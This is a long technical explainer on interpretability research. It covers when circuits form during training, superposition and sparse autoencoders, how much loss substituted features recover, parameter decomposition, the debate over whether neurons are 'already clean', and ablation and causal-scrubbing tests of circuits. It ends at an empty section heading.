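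In the Pythia models, a public series with saved training snapshots, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had begun as induction heads, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism may help models learn the more complex function vector mechanism, but they did not test this by blocking induction heads during training.

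### Circuits over a whole pretraining run

More recent work finds that the heads in a circuit keep changing after it forms. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked three models with about a billion weights each. About 1% of the way through training, the set of induction heads had reached 67% of its final size, but only about a third of the early circuit overlapped with the final one. In one model, the two heads with the strongest early induction behaviour later lost nearly all of it. A snapshot from early training can therefore show that a mechanism exists without showing which heads will carry it out later.

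A circuit can also lose importance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model, through about 4 trillion tokens of training. One test task was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. The study measured how much the model needed the circuit for this task. The score was between 50% and 70% during the main stage of training, then fell to between 9% and 13% after a final stage on curated data.

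Knowing when a circuit forms may also make training more efficient. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) selects ordinary training examples that strengthen a matching-and-copying circuit while it is forming. After 82 billion tokens, a model trained on this selection early in training matched the final validation performance of a model trained normally on 100 billion. It kept its advantage after the selection ended.

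### Suppressing a structure during training

Clamping helps a circuit to form, whereas Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, prevented a structure from forming. They trained versions of BERT, a language model that predicts words hidden at random positions in a text. Its loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. As the drop began, some attention heads specialised in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Soon afterwards the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

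To test whether the specialised heads caused these gains, the researchers added a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the prediction loss and the accuracy on grammatical judgements were:

| Grammatical attention | Prediction loss | Grammar accuracy |
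|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the structure was permanently suppressed, the model's grammatical ability never made its usual jump, and its final loss was higher. This is stronger evidence that the structure matters than an ablation after training would be, because the model had 100,000 steps to find a substitute. An early drop in loss, at about step 6,000, suggests that it found a partial one.

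However, the term penalises all attention to grammatically linked words, so it also blocks any other use the model might make of those words. A stronger structure also does not always lower the loss, since promoting it throughout training gave the worst loss of all. Chen and colleagues argue that the structure competes with other useful strategies early in training, which would explain why briefly suppressing it helped slightly. That advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

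### Many drops under a smooth curve

The loss curves of language models mostly decline smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that many sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve. In their model, a network learns separate skills, or *quanta*, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most useful skills first, and the share of tokens that need the kth most useful skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

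For a numerical example, take α = 1 and suppose that the loss on a token is 3 before the network learns the relevant skill and 1 afterwards. Suppose also that skill k takes 1,000 × k² steps to learn, because rarer skills get less practice:

| Skill | Share of tokens | Learned at step | Fall in average loss | Average loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 1,000 | 1.216 | 1.784 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 4,000 | 0.304 | 1.480 |
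| 3 | 6.8% | 9,000 | 0.135 | 1.345 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 16,000 | 0.076 | 1.269 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 100,000 | 0.012 | 1.116 |

Learning any skill causes the same sudden drop in loss, from 3 to 1, on the tokens that need it. In the average over all tokens, the drop for skill 10 is a hundredth the size of the drop for the first and would be hard to see. The average loss above its minimum of 1 shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of skills learned, and is 0.116 after ten skills and 0.012 after a hundred.

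Michaud and colleagues confirmed on an artificial task that a network's average loss can decline smoothly while its loss on each subtask stays level and then drops. The task combined 500 subtasks, some of which occurred much more often than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. The loss dropped at a different time for each subtask.

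The evidence from language models is weaker. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on a few tokens fell suddenly at one size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on several skills at once. They concede that learning may instead be gradual at every level, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They also grouped tokens by the similarity of their gradients to estimate how common different skills are. The group sizes declined with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. With an uncertainty of at least 0.2, this result is compatible with the theory but does not test it strictly.

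Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for hidden drops in loss within a single training run. Their method, POLCA, splits each change in a token's loss among directions in weight space. A direction's contribution is approximately the slope of the loss along it multiplied by the distance the weights moved along it. Tokens whose loss falls at the same time along the same direction probably benefit from the same newly learned skill.

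They tested POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, which sometimes requires carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped output digits by their ordinary loss curves, at most 51% of any group involved a carry. With POLCA, the highest share was 97%. POLCA forms groups for many directions separately, which gives it more chances to find a group made up mostly of carries, but the second direction alone yielded a group with 90%. About 36% of the POLCA groups showed a breakthrough after the ordinary loss curve had flattened, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

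In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. These groups are less conclusive, since the researchers labelled them partly by hand and nobody knew the correct skills beforehand. The method also needs frequent snapshots and a lot of computation, so Kangaslahti and colleagues have applied it only to small models. Other researchers track how structure forms with the learning coefficient, a measure of how simple a solution is.

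### Low loss from many partial rules

A single skill may consist of many small pieces. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or stored answers. Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the scores of matching answers. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180.

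A few such rules together can single out an answer, though none is enough by itself. Suppose that one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another even results, and a third results that leave remainder 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 meet all three conditions. A fourth neuron that boosts results from 130 to 165 leaves only 158, the correct answer.

The researchers first found a circuit that reproduced 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer, when they replaced all other activity with averages. Within this circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were sufficient. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic. They also found these heuristics early in training, so the heuristics did not replace an earlier mechanism. The researchers tested only prompts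 the model answered correctly, so the 96% figure does not cover its mistakes.

Later studies found more order among these neurons. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that the heuristics may be parts of circuits that handle units, tens and hundreds separately, though this comes from a small exploratory analysis. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B fall into groups that track the sum with different periods, such as 2, 5 and 10. A group with period 5 responds to the remainder after division by 5, which Nikankin and colleagues would count as a heuristic. The two accounts therefore differ less over what single neurons do than over whether the neurons form a system. For this model, the shared periods are good evidence that they form one.

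The model uses ordinary rather than modular addition, even for questions about months. Asked which month comes six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying the relevant activity from the question about months into an unrelated addition prompt, which made the model answer 14. When they repeated the test with questions about months that the model had got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activity produced the correct sum, in this case 30, in 63% of trials. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

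## Learned features and the share of loss they account for

The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are convenient to study because each follows a recognisable property of the sum. Many other neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Since 2022 the leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, with some interference between them. If networks do this, researchers have to extract the features from many neurons at once. They can then replace the network's own activity with the extracted features and measure how much the loss rises.

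### Why a network would share dimensions

A list of m numbers has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. Language models handle tens of thousands of tokens, and many more abstract properties, with activations of a few thousand numbers. When two features have directions that are not perpendicular, their inner product is nonzero and activity along one also registers along the other, which is called interference. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), positive inner products do the most harm because they are most likely to make an absent feature appear present.

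In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues worked out when the benefit outweighs the interference. Their toy network compresses a list x of feature values into a shorter list h, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Each feature is absent with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of a weighted reconstruction loss:

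L = Σᵢ Iᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ stands for how much feature i matters to the task.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can use the dimension for one feature and always output the average value for the other. It can also set W = (1, −1), so that the first feature pushes h up and the second pushes it down. When only one feature is present, the ReLU sets the false signal for the other to zero and the reconstruction is perfect. Errors arise only when both are present. For example, with values of 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the network outputs 0.5 and 0.

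If each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S, the average loss is p/3 − p²/4 with a dedicated dimension and p²/3 with a shared one:

| Probability p that a feature is present | Loss, one feature kept | Loss, dimension shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when p, the probability that each feature is active, is below 4/7. When features are rare, the loss from dropping one grows in proportion to p, whereas the loss from interference grows with p² because both features must be active at once. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing lowers the loss only when p is below 0.16, because keeping the second feature adds error to the more important one.

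Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a network with five features and two dimensions. When features were always present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it dropped only the least important feature. At 90% it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if they all have length 1, each feature leaks 31% of its strength to each neighbour. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) recounts the original work's measure of the dimensions available per feature, which is the number of dimensions divided by the sum of the squared weights. For this pentagon it is 2/5.

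The toy model shows that gradient descent produces superposition when features are sparse, but its designers chose the features and made them independent. *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, an article in The Decoder, describes some evidence from real language models, gathered by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore. If many directions share m dimensions without favouring any, their squared overlap averages about 1/m, so doubling the width should halve the error from interference. The researchers examined the output layers of models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. The vectors for different tokens overlapped, and the overlap shrank with width as predicted. Loss fell as a power of width, with a measured exponent of 0.91, close to the theoretical 1.

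In this explanation, a larger model has a lower loss because it represents the same things with less overlap. The rival theory of Michaud and colleagues attributes the lower loss to the larger model having learned rarer skills. But the measurements of overlap cover the output layer, where overlap is unavoidable as long as the vocabulary is larger than the width, so they are weaker evidence about features in the middle of a network.

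### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The explainer *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with three neurons, in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Each neuron takes part in two concepts, but there are no more concepts than neurons, and anyone who knows the patterns can separate the concepts exactly.

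A fourth concept makes the code ambiguous. Suppose that all three neurons firing equally means "toast". The activation (1, 1, 1) could then mean "toast" at full strength, or "cat", "chair" and "bread" at half strength each. Choosing between them requires an assumption, usually that few features are active at a time, which favours "toast".

A sparse autoencoder applies this assumption automatically. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Given an activation a, it computes

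f = ReLU(E·a + c)

â = D·f + d

The list f holds the strength of each feature. It is usually much longer than a, and most of its entries are zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so â is a weighted sum of directions. Training adjusts E, D, c and d to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises total feature strength, with λ setting the balance. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k strongest features. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so they interpret each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most and trying to describe what those inputs have in common.

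The method can find structure that isn't visible in single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied it to the early layers of an image classifier. Earlier researchers had found neurons that detect curves at various orientations, but some orientations were missing. The autoencoders produced curve detectors for some of the missing orientations and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

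The results were more disappointing in large language models. *God Help Us* reports that different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and that features were vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily help, because it often splits a broad feature into several narrow ones. In the extreme, it could assign a separate feature to every training example, which would make the explanation itself a form of memorisation.

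### Loss recovered

A dictionary with convincing labels could still miss most of what the network does. To test this, researchers run the network with â in place of a and compare three losses:

loss recovered = (L_broken − L_substituted) / (L_broken − L_original)

L_original is the network's normal loss. L_substituted is its loss when the researchers replace the activity with the dictionary's reconstruction, and L_broken is its loss when they replace the activity with zeros or its average.

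High percentages are easy to misread. OpenAI's published losses on its own code are 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Suppose that zeroing one layer of GPT-4 raised its loss to 3.60, and that putting in the dictionary's reconstruction brought it down to 0.99. The loss recovered would be

(3.60 − 0.99) / (3.60 − 0.91) = 2.61 / 2.69 = 97%

The remaining 3% is as large as the gap in loss between GPT-4 and its much weaker predecessor. The percentage recovered also depends on how much the baseline raises the loss. If zeroing the layer had raised the loss to 9.00, the same dictionary would score 99%.

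A network makes most of its improvement over guessing early in training, when it learns common words and simple patterns. The last few hundredths of loss take far more computation. Some researchers therefore convert the loss measured with the substitution into *pretraining compute recovered*, the fraction of its training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss. A score of 10% means that the model with the substitution predicts only as well as the original did after a tenth of its training computation.

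In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on a single layer of GPT-4. When they replaced that layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and left the other layers unchanged, the model's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. What the autoencoder failed to reconstruct therefore mattered a great deal to the loss, even with millions of features available. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) uses the 10% figure as its point of comparison.

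One reason this can happen is that the reconstruction error ‖a − â‖² weights all directions equally. A small error along a direction that later layers amplify can increase the loss more than a large error along a direction that hardly affects their output.

A dictionary that copied every activation unchanged would recover 100% of the loss and explain nothing, so a perfect score does not prove much by itself. Loss recovered is informative only if the number of active features is limited and someone has checked that people understand the features. Stricter tests, such as causal scrubbing, also check whether the features matter for the reasons an explanation gives.

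### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Another control applies sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. These networks have no learned computation, yet the autoencoders produce features that look interpretable, and common aggregate scores do not reliably separate these features from those of trained models.

This may be because the text already contains sparse, overlapping structure that a random network largely preserves, or because the random layers create such structure by mixing many inputs into few dimensions. Either way, a feature that responds to a certain word can come from the data alone, and some mathematical theories derive features from data statistics.

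Defenders of the method can reply that the control is stronger evidence against the scores than against the features. Some features in trained models clearly arise from learned computation, but a good average score doesn't identify them. Measuring loss recovered avoids part of the problem, because a random transformer predicts about as well as guessing and has no low loss to recover.

A trained network might perform well even when its activations are reconstructed from a dictionary that was never fitted to it. In two dimensions, for example, 16 arrows can be spaced evenly around a circle without any information about the network. Approximating each activation with a scaled copy of the closest arrow captures almost 99% of its squared length on average. Covering hundreds of dimensions takes vastly more arrows, but large dictionaries have millions and can use many at once. A learned dictionary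 therefore has to reconstruct activations better than a random one of the same size before its reconstruction counts as evidence about the network.

Gorton's curve detectors are better evidence than an average score because researchers knew which orientations were missing before the autoencoder ran, so the features it found could have failed to match them.

### Decomposing the weights instead

Even a perfect dictionary of activations would describe only what passes between the steps of a computation. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the weights, which carry out those steps. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that the method's first version needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical, and introduces a more scalable version. In 2026, Braun and colleagues extended this version to a complete small language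 model with four layers and 67 million weights.

The method rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent projects the input onto its direction v and adds a proportional amount of u to the output. Δ is the part of the weight matrix that the subcomponents don't cover, and training keeps it small. The method can handle superposition because it can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

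An auxiliary network then estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the importance is g, scaling the subcomponent to any strength between g and 1 should leave the model's prediction unchanged. A subcomponent can therefore be partly or fully removed if g = 0, but must stay at full strength if g = 1. Training pushes the importances down while testing many combinations of permitted strengths across subcomponents.

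"Faithfulness" has two meanings in this work. A decomposition is *parameter-faithful* if its pieces add up to the original weights, which the Δ term guarantees. It is *mechanistically faithful* if every set of pieces that includes the important ones reproduces the model's output on a given input. This is much harder to meet than the usual ablation test, in which researchers remove all the supposedly unimportant pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under the usual test. But removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so both are important under the stricter definition.

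In the 67-million-weight model, Braun and colleagues found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, with an average of 205 important for any one token. The loss depended on how they removed the rest:

| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones scaled at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
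| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a loss of ln 50,277, or 10.83. Against that baseline, a loss of 2.94 corresponds to 97% of the loss recovered, but the same model recovers less than 12% of the compute. The compute measure can exaggerate small increases in loss, because the loss curve is so flat by the end of training. Leaving out Δ raises the loss by 0.01 and loses almost a fifth of the compute. Both figures are worth reporting, along with the losses themselves.

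Braun and colleagues note that their figure of 8% to 27% is for the whole model, whereas Gao and colleagues' 10% came from replacing one layer. Decomposing a whole model is real progress, but the two models differ enormously in size and training, and few other studies report this measure, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

Random scaling might miss the most damaging combinations, so Braun and colleagues also searched for them, changing only pieces that the method had marked as unimportant. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the altered model's predictions match the original's. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so the decomposition is only partly faithful by its own definition. The researchers say it clearly does not resist attacks of 160 steps or more, but they doubt that complete resistance is desirable.

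In a post introducing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that the same search seemed important for identifying which pieces really contribute to an output, and that this casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other methods that don't use it.

The method has two advantages over dictionaries of activations. The number of subcomponents it used did not grow when the researchers made up to four times as many available, so it does not seem to keep splitting features. It also works on attention layers, where it found subcomponents spread across several heads. For a given number of active parts, it lost less performance than *transcoders*, which replace a layer's computation with a sparse approximation. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all the methods on matching objectives, although the transcoders then did worse on objectives they had not been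 trained on.

Editing a subcomponent is a more practical test of what it does. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes one that recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ";)" and ":(". When the researchers changed its output to the vector for "o", the model completed every emoticon as a shocked face. This shows that the subcomponent controls how the model completes emoticons, which a label based on its most active examples would not show. The edit had few side effects, although conventional retraining had even fewer.

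Another option is to train a network that is easier to decompose. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied models in which most weights are zero. They found that even in these models, only 12% to 31% of the weights had a single short description of their function.

### The dispute over "clean" neurons

All these methods assume that a network's own neurons are too tangled to read directly. On 15 October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata challenged that assumption in an essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". Cammarata had co-written the 2020 paper that made one polysemantic neuron famous. The neuron responds to both cats and cars and is part of InceptionV1, the image classifier that Gorton later studied.

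Cammarata now says the neuron responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate it, and round shapes inhibit it. A revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars. The V-shape label predicts responses that the label "cats and cars" does not. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

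The essay attributes most apparent mixing to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron that detects one concept comes to detect related ones during training. In one example, which thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron that detected "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, concepts share a neuron because they are unrelated and rarely occur together. Cammarata argues that networks group similar things almost everywhere, and that researchers mistook the results for arbitrary packing.

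In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of *poles* (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity) had one main function, often with small offshoots. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights and leaves the details to a technical companion paper.

These percentages count each end of a neuron separately, so a neuron with one role at its positive end and a different role at its negative end counts as two clean poles. If the ends were independent and 90% of poles were clean, 81% of neurons would be clean at both ends, and many of those would still have two roles. The percentages also depend on the chosen thresholds.

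The often-repeated jump from 1.7% to 90% compares different models and different standards, as thezvi points out. A closer comparison uses only GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of them, while in the new work, about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference, but better tools or a more generous definition of an interpreted neuron could.

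Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and led the work on modular addition, objects to the definition. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The "iy" neuron illustrates the difficulty. Its history may explain why it responds to "do it yourself", but someone who knew only its main function would not predict that response.

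Nanda also doubts that descriptions of single neurons can add up to a complete explanation. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The modular addition networks have a harmless version of this problem, since each neuron is easy to describe but the network is accurate only because the errors of many neurons cancel.

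Cammarata's supporters can answer that a neuron may have a meaning researchers don't yet recognize. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and examines a direction that tracks entropy. Its examples would seem unrelated until the researcher learned the concept. It is therefore reasonable to look harder for a common thread, as with the V shape. But it is also easy to invent one after seeing the examples, so a fair test would have someone use the label to predict the neuron's activity on new inputs.

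The essay is most convincing as a correction to the view that neurons mix concepts at random. It does not rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Even if its neurons don't mix concepts, the 67-million-weight model has to fit vectors for 50,277 tokens into 768 dimensions, and Gorton used autoencoders to find curve detectors in InceptionV1 that were not visible in any single neuron. The 90% is also a count of descriptions, not a measurement of loss. A neuron's offshoots and weak responses may be a minor part of its description and still improve many predictions. To test this, researchers would have to replace each neuron's activity with what its description predicts and measure the loss again.

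## Tests that replace parts of the network

Anyone who proposes a circuit claims that its parts produce the low loss on some task and that the rest of the network is irrelevant to that task. Researchers already test this by overwriting the activity outside the circuit and measuring the loss again. If the loss stays low, the circuit is sufficient for the task. The result can depend heavily on what replaces the original activity.

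### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Zero ablation sets the activity of a part of the network to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Resampling ablation replaces it with the same part's activity on a different, randomly chosen input.

Suppose a part outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and later layers have learned to subtract 5 from it, so they normally work with −1 or 1. Zero ablation gives them −5, which never occurred in training, so the loss may jump even if the part carries no useful information. Mean ablation gives them 0, which is closer to the normal values but also never occurs. Resampling gives them −1 or 1, but the value is unrelated to the current input.

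*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that resampling best matches what people mean when they call a part irrelevant. Later layers may depend on an irrelevant part having typical values, but not on its value for a particular input. Mean ablation can also make a circuit look better than it is. If a part's output varies between 4 and 6 only because of noise, fixing it at 5 removes noise that interferes with the real network.

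The kind of ablation also affects which task the circuit has to explain. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example of a tiny transformer whose designers wrote its algorithm directly into the weights. It computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One connection carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling preserves this information and the circuit can omit the connection. Zero ablation removes the information, so the connection has to be part of the circuit. Both circuits are correct, but the one found with resampling explains only how the model computes the proportion once the positions are given.

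### Causal scrubbing step by step

Ordinary ablation tests whether a part of the network matters, while causal scrubbing also tests what information that part carries. Causal scrubbing requires a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph of the proposed explanation, and a list of which nodes in the two graphs correspond.

In an example adapted from the post, a network receives three numbers and must decide whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and node D combines the results. Node C and the third number are irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), whose correct answer is yes, the test works like this:

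1. Pick a random input on which D should give the same result, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. On that input, A's condition holds and B's does not. Pick a separate random input that agrees with each of these results, such as (4, 9, 1) for A and (7, 2, 6) for B.
3. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 4 and take the other two numbers from another random input. For B, keep only the 2.
4. Compute C on a completely random input.
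5. Feed these activations of A, B and C into D, and measure the loss against the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

The researchers repeat this for many inputs and average the loss. If the hypothesis is right, the swaps preserve everything that matters and the loss hardly changes. If A secretly depends on the second number as well, the mixed inputs will disrupt it and the loss will rise. The score is

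recovered loss = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

This has the same form as the loss recovered by a sparse autoencoder, but the baseline L_shuffled is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers among the inputs.

### Results on brackets and induction

Redwood Research first tested a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not, although both contain two brackets of each kind. The first claim was that three attention heads pass on all the important information. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the other checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. The second claim was about how the first two heads get their information, and the third was about how the remaining head gets its information.

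| Claims tested together | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| First and second | 88% |
| First and third | 84% |
| All three | 72% |

A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, which makes the test harder to pass. The test of the full hypothesis mixed activity from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

The 72% figure is hard to judge. The original network's loss was 0.0003. If every answer had that loss, a wrong answer given with the same confidence would have a loss of −ln 0.0003, or 8.1. If the answers were split evenly between the two options, shuffling them would make half of them wrong, for a baseline loss of about 4.06. Recovering 72% would then leave a loss of 1.14, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving both options a probability of one half. Yet the scrubbed network could still be right 86% of the time, because confident mistakes on the other 14% would account for almost all the loss.

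The second test concerned induction heads in a two-layer, attention-only model. The standard account, in which one head passes on the previous token and another matches and copies, recovered only 35% of the loss on text where induction is likely to help. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by revising the account to let the induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include more of the information the head receives from the first layer. The standard account therefore describes part of the mechanism but leaves out much of what makes it effective.

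Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later commented on the post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Shlegeris regards the low scores as evidence that interpretability explanations are less complete than they seem, and says the scores led the group to stop this line of research. However, another commenter reports that the explanation of modular addition held up quite well under a version of the same test.

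### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

An average can hide errors that go in opposite directions. Suppose that two parts of a network contribute to the margin of the correct answer over a single wrong one. On input 1 they contribute 3 and −1, and on input 2 they contribute 1 and 1. The margin is 2 both times, because the second part evens out the first. Someone who wrongly calls the second part irrelevant would get these results:

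| Second part | Margin on input 1 | Margin on input 2 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean ablation | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Resampling ablation | 2 or 4 | 0 or 2 | 2 |

The wrong hypothesis gets a perfect score on average margin with either ablation. The cross-entropy loss reveals part of the mistake, because it rises more when a margin shrinks than it falls when a margin grows by the same amount. Here resampling raises the average loss from 0.13 to 0.24. But differences in loss can also cancel across inputs. If the network's losses on two inputs are 0.2 and 1.0 and the circuit's are 1.0 and 0.2, both average 0.6, even though the circuit fails to reproduce the network's behaviour on either input.

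Comparing the predictions input by input solves this problem, and so does searching for the worst replacement that a hypothesis permits. Causal scrubbing also cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. For example, if the strings that start with an opening bracket were exactly those with even length, a part that detects even length would pass the test for detecting an opening bracket at the start.

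### Scores that change with the method

Errors also cancel out in practice. The best-studied circuit in a language model completes a sentence about two people with the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues found this circuit in GPT-2 small and reported that it recovered 87% of the network's margin between the two names. Miller and colleagues found that it was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

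The average score depended on how the test was run. It rose substantially when Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they used resampling instead of means, and again when they overwrote activity at every token position. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which cut individual connections at specific token positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full network did.

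A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers take the ratio of the average margins or the average of the ratios. Suppose the network's margins on two prompts are 1 and 4, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.5, or 80%, but the average of the ratios is (200% + 50%)/2, or 125%. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of methods, so a score of 87% from one cannot be compared directly with 87% from another.

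Formal statistical tests are an alternative to a single score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, defined three strict ones:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
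- *Minimality*: every connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection added at random.

Two circuits that people had programmed into transformers passed all three tests. None of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models passed the equivalence test. An induction circuit passed the other two tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuit for names failed all three, as did one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the names circuit and 50% of those in the years circuit without making either less faithful.

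The two circuits that failed every test were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The equivalence test is strict because it measures how often the circuit does worse, not by how much, so a circuit that scored slightly lower on every input would fail.

### Weight-sparse transformers

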